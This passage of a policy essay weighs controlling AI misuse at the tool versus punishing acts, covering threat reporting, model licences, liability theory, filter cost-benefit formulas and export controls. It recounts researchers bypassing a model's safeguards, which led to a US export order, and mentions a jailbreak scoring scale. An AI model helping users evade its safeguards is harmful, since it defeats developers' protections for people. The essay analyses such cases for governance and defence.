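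American states are also testing OpenAI's responsibility. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for marketing ChatGPT as safe, and that the state's attorney general is running a criminal investigation over a shooting at Florida State University. It also quotes Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, who sees Tumbler Ridge as evidence that companies should be required to report threats rather than left to regulate themselves.

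Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, now before Canada's Parliament, would set up a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at the greater of 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million. Operators would also need emergency measures for crises, and Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* adds that they would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting. The Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, mentions no duty to call the police. On 5 December the bill was still in committee, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected amendments in the new year. Ten months after the shooting, OpenAI had changed its practice,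 but Canada had no new law that would have required the company to call the police.

### The cost to privacy

Companies can only find dangerous conversations by examining many harmless ones. People tell chatbots about illness, money, sex and dark moods, and some will stop if they expect a stranger to read what they write. The Epoch Times' commentary on the Canadian bill, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, focuses on section 51, which would require chatbots to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause serious harm. The commentary opposes the bill, but its argument that operators would have to monitor everything is hard to dispute, since a system can't interrupt a conversation it hasn't scanned. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill's duties don't apply to private messaging features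 on "online services", its category for sites other than social media and chatbots. A person confiding in a friend through such a site could therefore have more legal protection from monitoring than one confiding in a chatbot.

The government accepts that there is a constitutional question. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects protected rights, lists security against unreasonable search and freedom of expression among them. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues that online platforms could suppress lawful speech to avoid fines, as Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) reports.

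Automated scanning intrudes less than human review, and human review less than a police visit. Referrals also suffer from the base-rate problem that makes so many filter blocks mistaken. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 million people use a chatbot, 50 of them are planning an attack, and the company wrongly refers only one innocent user in 100,000. The police would receive the names of about 5,000 innocent people and at most 50 attackers. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals a quarter suggest a much stricter threshold, which protects innocent users but makes the company more likely to miss a real attacker. If courts hold companies liable for failing to report and nobody penalizes them for reporting too much, they will probably report too much. A workable duty to report would need a defined threshold and, I think, some penalty for careless referrals.

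### Licences for models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models cannot search users' logs or close their accounts, so they put their restrictions in the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates a usage policy that forbids military applications, among other things, and anyone who passes the model on must include the licence. Responsible AI licences, which the makers of Stable Diffusion and BLOOM adopted, go further and require users to impose the same use restrictions on whoever gets the model next. Other developers impose no restrictions on use. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

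In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military use. The evidence came from the researchers' own published papers. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it couldn't withdraw a model the researchers already had.

A developer could in principle sue someone who breaks its usage policy, but Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that it might well lose. A copyright licence permits something, such as copying, that the law would otherwise forbid. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which a training process produces with little direct human authorship, or most of what a model writes. If so, the developer has no copyright in them to license. It could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the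 people who agreed to it, which may not include someone who got the model from a third party. Federal copyright law may also override state contract claims that try to recreate copyright. When they wrote, no developer had gone to court seeking damages or an injunction to enforce such terms.

The argument matters less for hosted models, because a company can close an account without going to court. The threat of losing access may matter a great deal to a business that has built its product on one model. For downloaded models, the licence mostly influences people who want to be seen to comply, such as large firms with legal departments. Henderson and Lemley don't entirely regret the weakness of these terms, because many of them also restrict competition and discourage independent research. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are wrong.

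### How ordinary law reaches the same conduct

Existing law already forbids many harmful uses of AI, usually without mentioning AI. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case, that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under an old rule that makes lawyers answerable for what they sign, and didn't need to make any finding about the model. Opposing counsel noticed the problem when they couldn't find the cases. The lawyers' names were on the filings, and the judge already had power over them.

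In most cases, rules are harder to enforce, first because somebody has to notice the act. A job applicant who receives a rejection email can't tell whether a model ranked the applications, let alone whether it ranked them unfairly. Some sector laws address this by requiring disclosure. American lenders, for instance, must give specific reasons on request to people they refuse credit. Anthropic's requirement that customers disclose their use of AI could also help, if customers comply.

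The law also needs a person to hold responsible, and that person must be alive to be punished. The Tumbler Ridge attacker died by suicide, so prosecutors had nobody to charge for the killings, which is one reason the civil claims target OpenAI. Criminal law can do little to deter someone who expects to die. It is also weak against anonymous offenders, since a fraudster who uses an open-weight model and a stolen identity may leave no record of their real name.

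Finally, a court must have power over that person. The operators behind the Russian influence campaign may have broken laws on fraud or copyright in the countries they targeted, but courts there would struggle to bring them to trial. The account ban was a small penalty and is probably the only one they will face.

Sector law meets these conditions more easily than criminal law does, because it mostly governs businesses that have licences, premises and records. A hospital or a bank can't open a new account under another name after an inspector finds a breach. The landlord who skips the human review Anthropic requires risks losing access to Claude. If the ranking rejects tenants because of their race, American housing law applies to the landlord whichever model produced the ranking, and the rejected tenants can sue.

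## When is it better to stop a harm at the tool than to punish the act?

Punishing an act works only if somebody notices it, the authorities can identify who did it, and that person has something to lose. Economists who study law have asked since the 1980s what to do when one of these conditions fails. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who wrote much of the standard theory, began with accidents. He compared liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, with regulation, which sets requirements in advance and enforces them whether or not anyone gets hurt.

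### Liability after harm, regulation before it

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they will face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. If the people who do an activity know its dangers best, liability works well, because they can choose precautions that fit their circumstances. If the government knows more, it should act before the harm occurs. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an insecticide that only the state knows to cause cancer. The threat of a lawsuit won't make users more careful, because they don't know about the danger.

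An AI developer that has tested its model on hundreds of attacks knows far more than most customers about how dangerous the model's code could be. But the developer can't tell whether a customer owns the servers they ask about, which the customer knows.

The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker when the wrongdoer is poor or hard to find. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses this mathematically. A person spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, society wants the person to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. But a person who has assets y, and who faces a lawsuit with probability q after an accident, will minimise

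x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

because nobody can pay out more than they own. Suppose someone could do $10 million of damage, owns $50,000, and has a one in five chance of facing a lawsuit. That person will be only as careful as if the damage were $10,000. Lawyers call people who can't pay in full "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that firms can be judgment proof too.

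Regulation avoids this problem but has a different one. The regulator in Shavell's analysis can't observe how much harm each person might do, so it sets a single standard that suits the average risk. That standard requires too much care from low-risk people and too little from high-risk people. An output filter has the same defect when it treats the programmer and the intruder alike.

Shavell finds that it is usually best to use regulation and liability together. If the threat of liability makes the most dangerous people do more than the standard requires, the regulator can set a lower standard. If people have so little to lose that the threat never has this effect, liability adds nothing. For AI, this suggests that filters can be looser where lawsuits, prosecutions and account closures already deter misuse, as they probably do for a registered company thinking of cheating its customers.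 Filters need to be stricter where the likely offenders don't expect to be taken to court.

A theory of accidents applies only partly to intruders, because they act deliberately. Shavell's 2003 chapter also covers deliberate acts and distinguishes three times at which the law can intervene. The law can prevent the act, as when a city fences off a reservoir to keep people from polluting it. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when an inspector fines a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can intervene only after harm occurs.

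Punishing the act can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by a penalty for the harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the act is worth preventing. If the law punishes only when harm occurs, it deters only offenders with at least 500 in assets, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the law imposes a penalty every time someone commits the act, 50 in assets is enough. This is an argument for offences like the one in Britain's Computer Misuse Act that a person can commit before any break-in.

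The calculation assumes that the authorities catch everyone. If they don't, the standard remedy is to raise the fine to the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a break-in that does $1 million of damage and has a one in a hundred chance of leading to a conviction, the fine would be $100 million, which very few people could pay. Prison can add to the threat, but it is expensive for society and does little to deter an anonymous offender in another country.

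Shavell prefers prevention in such cases, provided it is cheap. Fencing the reservoir costs less than stationing police around it, whereas putting an officer in every car to stop bad driving would be far too expensive. Like the fence, an output filter runs automatically and costs little per request. But most people who ask about software flaws have a good reason to ask, whereas hardly anyone has a good reason to climb into a reservoir. Shavell argues that when the state can't tell what a person will do, it may do better to punish the dangerous act than to prevent a whole class of mostly harmless acts.

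### Who should do the preventing

Governments seldom control access to a tool themselves when a company owns it. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who can decline to approve a client's false accounts. Kraakman argues that this liability makes sense only when ordinary penalties fail to deter serious misconduct and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop it reliably, even when wrongdoers look for a more obliging gatekeeper, and the law must be able to make them detect it at reasonable cost.

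AI developers meet these conditions unevenly. The first holds for anonymous or suicidal offenders but not for businesses. The second is doubtful for the largest developers, which already refuse many requests to protect their reputations, though other developers restrict much less. The third is the hardest to meet, because an intruder whom one company turns away can try another or download an open-weight model. The fourth depends on the harm, since abusive images are fairly easy to detect but plans for a burglary are not.

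Credit card fraud law is an example of a gatekeeper rule that works well. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. Financial institutions then usually bear the loss, which gives them a reason to invest in security. A bank also loses money when it declines a genuine purchase, so it has to weigh both kinds of mistake. An AI developer that had to pay for every misuse, but lost only a few cents of revenue on each wrongly blocked request, would have a strong incentive to over-block.

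Liability can also discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews research by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on firms that are liable for their employees' offences whether or not the firm was at fault. Monitoring helps such a firm prevent offences, but it also produces evidence against the firm when prevention fails, so the firm may choose to monitor less. One solution is to make the firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable steps to monitor.

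Chatbot companies face a similar incentive, although their users are not their employees. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting relies on what OpenAI's reviewers allegedly saw and recommended. The province would have had much less evidence if the company had never reviewed the flagged account. If courts base liability on what a company knew without also requiring it to look, they will reward companies that don't look.

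A milder rule would require gatekeepers to tell regulators about clients they suspect of wrongdoing, but not to stop those clients. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal for such a duty, modelled on money-laundering rules, in addition to existing gatekeeper liability. A similar duty for AI companies would let a public authority decide what to do about a worrying user, but it would not stop an attack that follows within the hour.

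### Crime-proof design

Some legal scholars go further and ask whether the state should design crimes out of existence. Edward Cheng argued in 2006 that American law relies too heavily on threats and too little on structures that make an offence hard to commit. Employers, for example, deduct income tax before paying wages, so most workers have little chance to evade it.

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, calls the strongest preventive measures "impossibility structures". They make a crime impossible to commit, whereas ordinary criminal law tells people not to commit it. Rich's main example is a sensor system that would detect alcohol and stop a drunk driver's car from moving, which could prevent deaths instead of punishing the driver afterwards. Rich weighs this benefit against the driver's autonomy and privacy, the financial cost, and the errors any device will make. He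 also considers that some crimes do good, as when a drunk driver is the only person who can take an injured friend to hospital, that criminal trials teach people what society condemns, and that people may stop debating whether a rule is right if nobody can break it.

Jonathan Zittrain argued in his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet* that once a manufacturer can control a device after selling it, a government can use that control to enforce its rules almost perfectly. He worried that people would then lose the protection that imperfect enforcement gives them against bad rules, including the discretion of police officers, prosecutors and juries.

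Hosted AI models are a clear case of what Zittrain feared, because the developer can change overnight what the model will do for every customer. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic blocked and then permitted requests to look for software vulnerabilities, and no court or legislature decided either change. A user who is wrongly blocked has no judge to appeal to. This matters little for a single request, but it will matter more if a few companies' models become the main way people write, program and do research.

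The car sensor measures blood alcohol, which is what the law prohibits. An AI filter has to predict from a request what the person intends to do later, and as a result many more of its errors affect people who were never going to break the law.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell apply much of this reasoning to AI. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes and describe a "Misuse Chain" with three stages at which someone can intervene. First, a person acquires the capabilities that the misuse requires. Next, the misuse harms people, as when a false story spreads on social media. Finally, society responds, for example by punishing the offender or changing the rules.

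The first stage includes more than AI. A list of new toxins does no damage unless someone can also make and spread them, so companies that synthesise chemicals can help prevent harm by screening orders, even if no AI model refuses a request. Similarly, an influence campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, so a platform could require identity documents or a small fee for each account. This would hinder human propagandists as well as automated ones.

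Some early measures make later ones easier without blocking anything. A developer can put an invisible watermark in the images its model makes, so that platforms can recognise them. It can also keep logs that let the police trace a user. Anderljung and Hazell favour such measures because they have little effect on legitimate use.

The paper argues that interventions later in the chain leading to harm are generally better targeted, because whoever intervenes can see what a person produced and did with it. This is also why police mostly investigate crimes after they happen. But governments try to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, because these weapons are very hard to defend against and threatening retaliation risks escalation. The paper concludes that restricting capabilities is justified when later measures are inadequate, the potential harm is great, and the restriction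 can be well targeted.

### When does a filter pay?

Almost any attempt to stop misuse also obstructs legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They measure it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that the measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake, times its average effect on the misuses divided by its average effect on the legitimate uses. (One sentence of the paper inverts the second ratio, but the formula is clear.) A measure does more good than harm if the product is greater than one.

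A simpler version of the same test uses totals. Let M be the number of misuses a filter stops, r the share of those users who get the same help elsewhere, and H the average harm of a misuse. Let L be the number of legitimate requests it blocks and V the average value lost on each. Blocking pays when

M × (1 − r) × H > L × V

For example, the invented filter stops 99 malicious requests a day and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs the user $1 worth of time or usefulness, the filter costs about $50,000 a day, so it is worthwhile only if the average misuse would have done more than about $505 of harm. If half the malicious users find a substitute, the filter prevents only about 50 misuses a day, and the break-even harm doubles to about $1,010. Anderljung and Hazell's ratios give the same results.

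| Malicious users who find the same help elsewhere | Break-even harm if a wrong block costs $1 | Break-even harm if a wrong block costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $505 | $10,100 |
| Half | $1,010 | $20,200 |
| 90% | $5,050 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $50,500 | $1.01 million |

H must be averaged over all malicious requests, including the many that would have done no damage. Suppose one in a thousand would have led to a $1 million break-in and the rest to no damage. The average harm is then $1,000, so the filter is worthwhile if none of the requesters can get the same help elsewhere, and falls just short if half of them can. Nobody knows the figures well enough to settle a case this close, so the formula is more useful at the extremes. If one malicious request in a million would have led to an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, the average harm is $1 million, and the filter is worthwhile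 in almost every cell of the table.

Legitimate users can find substitutes too. If half of them get an equally good answer from another model at no cost, the loss from over-blocking also halves, and the break-even harm goes back to $505. So substitutes weaken the case for a filter only when malicious users are better at finding them than legitimate users are. That is likely with professional criminals, who have time and contacts, but less likely with someone acting on impulse.

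A developer should apply the test to each tightening of a filter as well as to the whole filter. Suppose a loose setting stops 90 misuses and blocks 5,000 legitimate requests, while a strict setting stops 99 and blocks 10,000. If each wrong block costs $1 and there are no substitutes, the strict setting as a whole breaks even when the average misuse does about $101 of harm. But moving from the loose setting to the strict one blocks 5,000 more legitimate requests to stop nine more misuses, so that step breaks even only at about $556 per misuse. If the average misuse does $300 of harm, the strict setting is better than no filter, but the loose setting is better still.

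### Is safety a property of the model?

All of these calculations depend on how well a filter can distinguish misuse from legitimate use. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that for most misuse it can't, however good it becomes, because the model doesn't have the relevant facts. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. The message might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, but a marketing email or a note from a colleague could use the same words. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write legitimate ones too.

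They draw the same conclusion about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. They also apply it to biological weapons. Most questions a would-be attacker asks concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers can monitor accounts more easily than they can build safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and at any attack that followed. They would require everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. Anderljung and Hazell,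 who support some restrictions on capabilities, agree that measures that protect the recipient may work best against phishing.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts several of their points but objects to the blanket conclusion. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it or the setting in which people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and care.

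The argument against relying on the model requires that requests don't reveal their purpose, that the legitimate requests resembling harmful ones are too valuable to give up, and that other defences stand between the output and the victim. O'Keefe needs only one of these premises to fail for some important harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give two examples. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so a model needs no context to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also first listed sexual images of real people without their consent as an exception, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to refuse all nude images, because the world loses much less than it would if models refused to write emails.

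O'Keefe is therefore right on the narrow point, but his reply doesn't show that most defences belong in the model. Biology is the harder test, and later events partly support each side. At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology requests, which was roughly the drawback Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. The narrower classifier that followed showed that there are options between refusing all bioengineering requests and refusing none, though it still hinders professional drug developers.

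AI agents weaken the first premise. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has enough context to recognise the fraud. A criminal can hide the fraud by giving each step to a separate session, but that takes effort and some won't bother. The third premise has also weakened for hacking. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models' ability to find vulnerabilities automatically added little risk. Rescorla writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that existing models can mount sophisticated cyber attacks.

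Some ways of controlling a model don't depend on guessing users' intentions. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI safety, distinguishes alignment, which depends on context and preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model can do even when users try to get round them. A model that never learned to do something can't do it for anyone, whatever the context. But legitimate users lose the ability too, and the paper lists as an unsolved problem that a model may assemble a dangerous ability from harmless pieces of knowledge.

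### Six tests

These arguments yield six tests for choosing where to control a harm, and most correspond to a term in the break-even formula. Recognisability determines how many legitimate requests a filter blocks for each misuse it stops. Reversibility affects the harm per misuse, because a bank can refund a stolen payment but nobody can undo a death. Substitutes and the value of lawful use are terms in the formula themselves.

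The other two tests reduce the number of misuses that can be counted as prevented by a filter. A filter prevents nothing if the law would have deterred the offender anyway, or if the offender would have failed at a later chokepoint, a step that every offender has to pass and that a few identifiable parties control. A phishing email has to get past the mail service, the browser and often the bank, so the model is only one of several places to stop it. For some harms, the model may be the last place to stop them.

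| Test | Control the tool when | Control the act when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisability | The request or output is itself evidence of the harm | The same words serve lawful and unlawful purposes |
| Reversibility | The damage is permanent or spreads faster than anyone can respond | Victims can recover their losses, or defenders can repair the damage |
| Deterrability | Offenders are anonymous, out of reach, penniless or ready to die | Offenders have names, assets or licences to lose |
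| Substitutes | Malicious users would struggle to get the same help elsewhere | Other models, or a search engine, would help them just as well |
| Number of chokepoints | Nobody could stop the harm after the model has answered | Mail services, banks, suppliers or platforms can stop it later |
| Value of lawful use | Few legitimate users want the output, or they lose little without it | Many people need the output for valuable work |

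## What does export control of dual-use technology show?

An aluminium tube may end up in an aircraft or in a centrifuge that enriches uranium for a bomb, and its manufacturer can seldom tell which from the order. Governments have controlled the export of such goods for decades, with rules about the item, the buyer and the purpose. In June 2026 the US government applied this system to an AI model that anyone could subscribe to.

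### Lists, licences and catch-all rules

Export control starts with lists of controlled goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporters of nuclear technology coordinate their rules, lists aluminium tubes wider than 75 millimetres if the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, agrees on similar lists for weapons and for dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. Neither body can make law, so each member writes the entries into its national law. *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) explains that the main US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through detailed regulations.

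An exporter whose product meets a listed threshold may need a licence, depending on the destination. The application names the buyer and the intended use, and officials can refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. Other rules depend on the buyer alone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions, many of which can't receive even ordinary American goods without a licence.

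Iraq's purchases in the 1980s showed how much an export control list can miss. Iraq bought Western equipment through front companies and claimed it was for civilian use. Matrix Churchill, a British toolmaker that Iraqi interests had bought, shipped lathes that could make artillery shells. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had also been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method from the American wartime bomb project. Export lists had largely omitted the parts for this method because the nuclear powers had abandoned it long before.

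The United States introduced catch-all export controls in 1991, and the European Union followed in 1994. Under these rules, an exporter needs a licence even for goods that are not on a control list if it knows they are going to a weapons programme, or if the government informs it of that risk. A rule that depends on knowledge gives firms a reason not to ask questions, so American regulations treat a firm that deliberately avoids the facts as if it knew them. The same approach is one way to deal with AI companies that would rather not monitor their users.

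The government can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and privately by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and public restrictions often follow.

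An export does not have to cross a border. If an American firm shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India. This "deemed export" rule exempts lawful permanent residents. It mostly affects employers and universities, which know the nationality of the people they hire or admit.

Each of these rules has a rough equivalent in AI:

| Export rule | What it depends on | Nearest equivalent in AI |
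|---|---|---|
| List with thresholds | Technical properties of the item | Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute |
| Licence | One buyer and one stated purpose | Vetted access to a less restricted model |
| End-user list | The buyer's identity | Bans on accounts and on people who return after a ban |
| Catch-all | What the seller knows about the purpose | Closing an account after the logs reveal a plan |
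| Deemed export | Nationality of a recipient at home | The order of June 2026 |

### The intrusion software mistake

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries tried to restrict the trade in spyware. European firms such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had been selling it to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The countries defined "intrusion software" as software that can evade detection or defeat a device's protections, and that extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They listed the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

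A security researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then explains it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the 2013 wording, that explanation could be a controlled export. BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Security companies feared they would need licences to discuss ongoing attacks with their own foreign staff. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

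BIS abandoned its draft rule, and the United States reopened talks with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, with outside security experts in its delegation. In December 2017 the group exempted know-how exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. It also narrowed the entry on systems that operate intrusion software to cover only those that command and control it. The American rule took effect only in 2022. It lets companies export most of these tools without a licence, with tighter conditions for some foreign governments.

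The original 2013 definition described a technique, and because attackers and defenders use the same techniques, it also caught defensive work. Adding a purpose to the definition solved most of the problem. The European Union went further in 2021 with a catch-all rule that requires a licence for unlisted surveillance tools if the authorities inform the exporter that a buyer may use them for repression. Regulators can write such rules because an exporter has a named customer and time to ask questions. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks some of the same defensive work, and it can judge a user's purpose only from the conversation.

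### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control list entry for AI and capped chip exports to many countries. The rule required a licence to export the weights (learned parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

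Weights fit export law better than anything else in AI because, as Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, they are the technology itself. The rule's problems were in its other provisions and its politics. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". The weights entry was therefore never really tested. However, the entry relied on training compute, which o1 had already shown to be a poor guide to ability.

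The withdrawal mattered a year later because, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, officials who wanted to control an AI model in June 2026 had no suitable entry on the list, so they used a letter.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted organisations. It had told the government the release date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called.

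Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. By about 10 p.m. Fable's users, including Americans, had lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

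Anthropic protects its users' privacy by not collecting their nationality. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka finds this ironic, because the shutdown would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had collected it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the restriction could also apply to any internal tool that passes prompts to the model. An American company whose coding assistant ran on Fable might have made an export each time a Canadian employee used it.

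The government described the order as a reluctant last step. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If the officials were right about the workaround, their alarm was reasonable, because only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos.

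People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and say that the first call came without details. Anthropic's review found that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also contained one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

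Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the same things ordinary defenders ask. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

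The published evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, although the company produced much of it. The government has released no evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). The evidence about the phone calls of 12 June comes mostly from anonymous sources on each side, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic brushed officials off. I think a short pause would have been defensible, since nobody could be sure within a day how far the bypass reached. It is harder to defend shutting off a widely used product for nearly three weeks over a weakness that free models could match.

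The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. It had also promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company breaks these promises, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

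*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the reversal shows such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be so, but the government also got a fix and closer supervision of later releases, which were most of what it had wanted.

The order restricted people by nationality, but officials objected to a gap in an output filter, and a stricter filter helped end the dispute. Export law served here as a way to control what the model produced. It was poorly suited to this, because nationality is a poor guide to intentions. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a Canadian programmer checking her own web server would have lost access to the model, while an American intruder would have kept it.

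Anthropic has since proposed something closer to a list threshold. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion. Officials had no agreed measure like this when they acted.

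### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

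The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require licences for Canadians and Britons. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice procedure that the act prescribes for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later said that officials had not put the order through an interagency review and did not need to.

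A deeper difficulty is that Fable's users receive only answers to their prompts, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to a Senate committee. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had this power.

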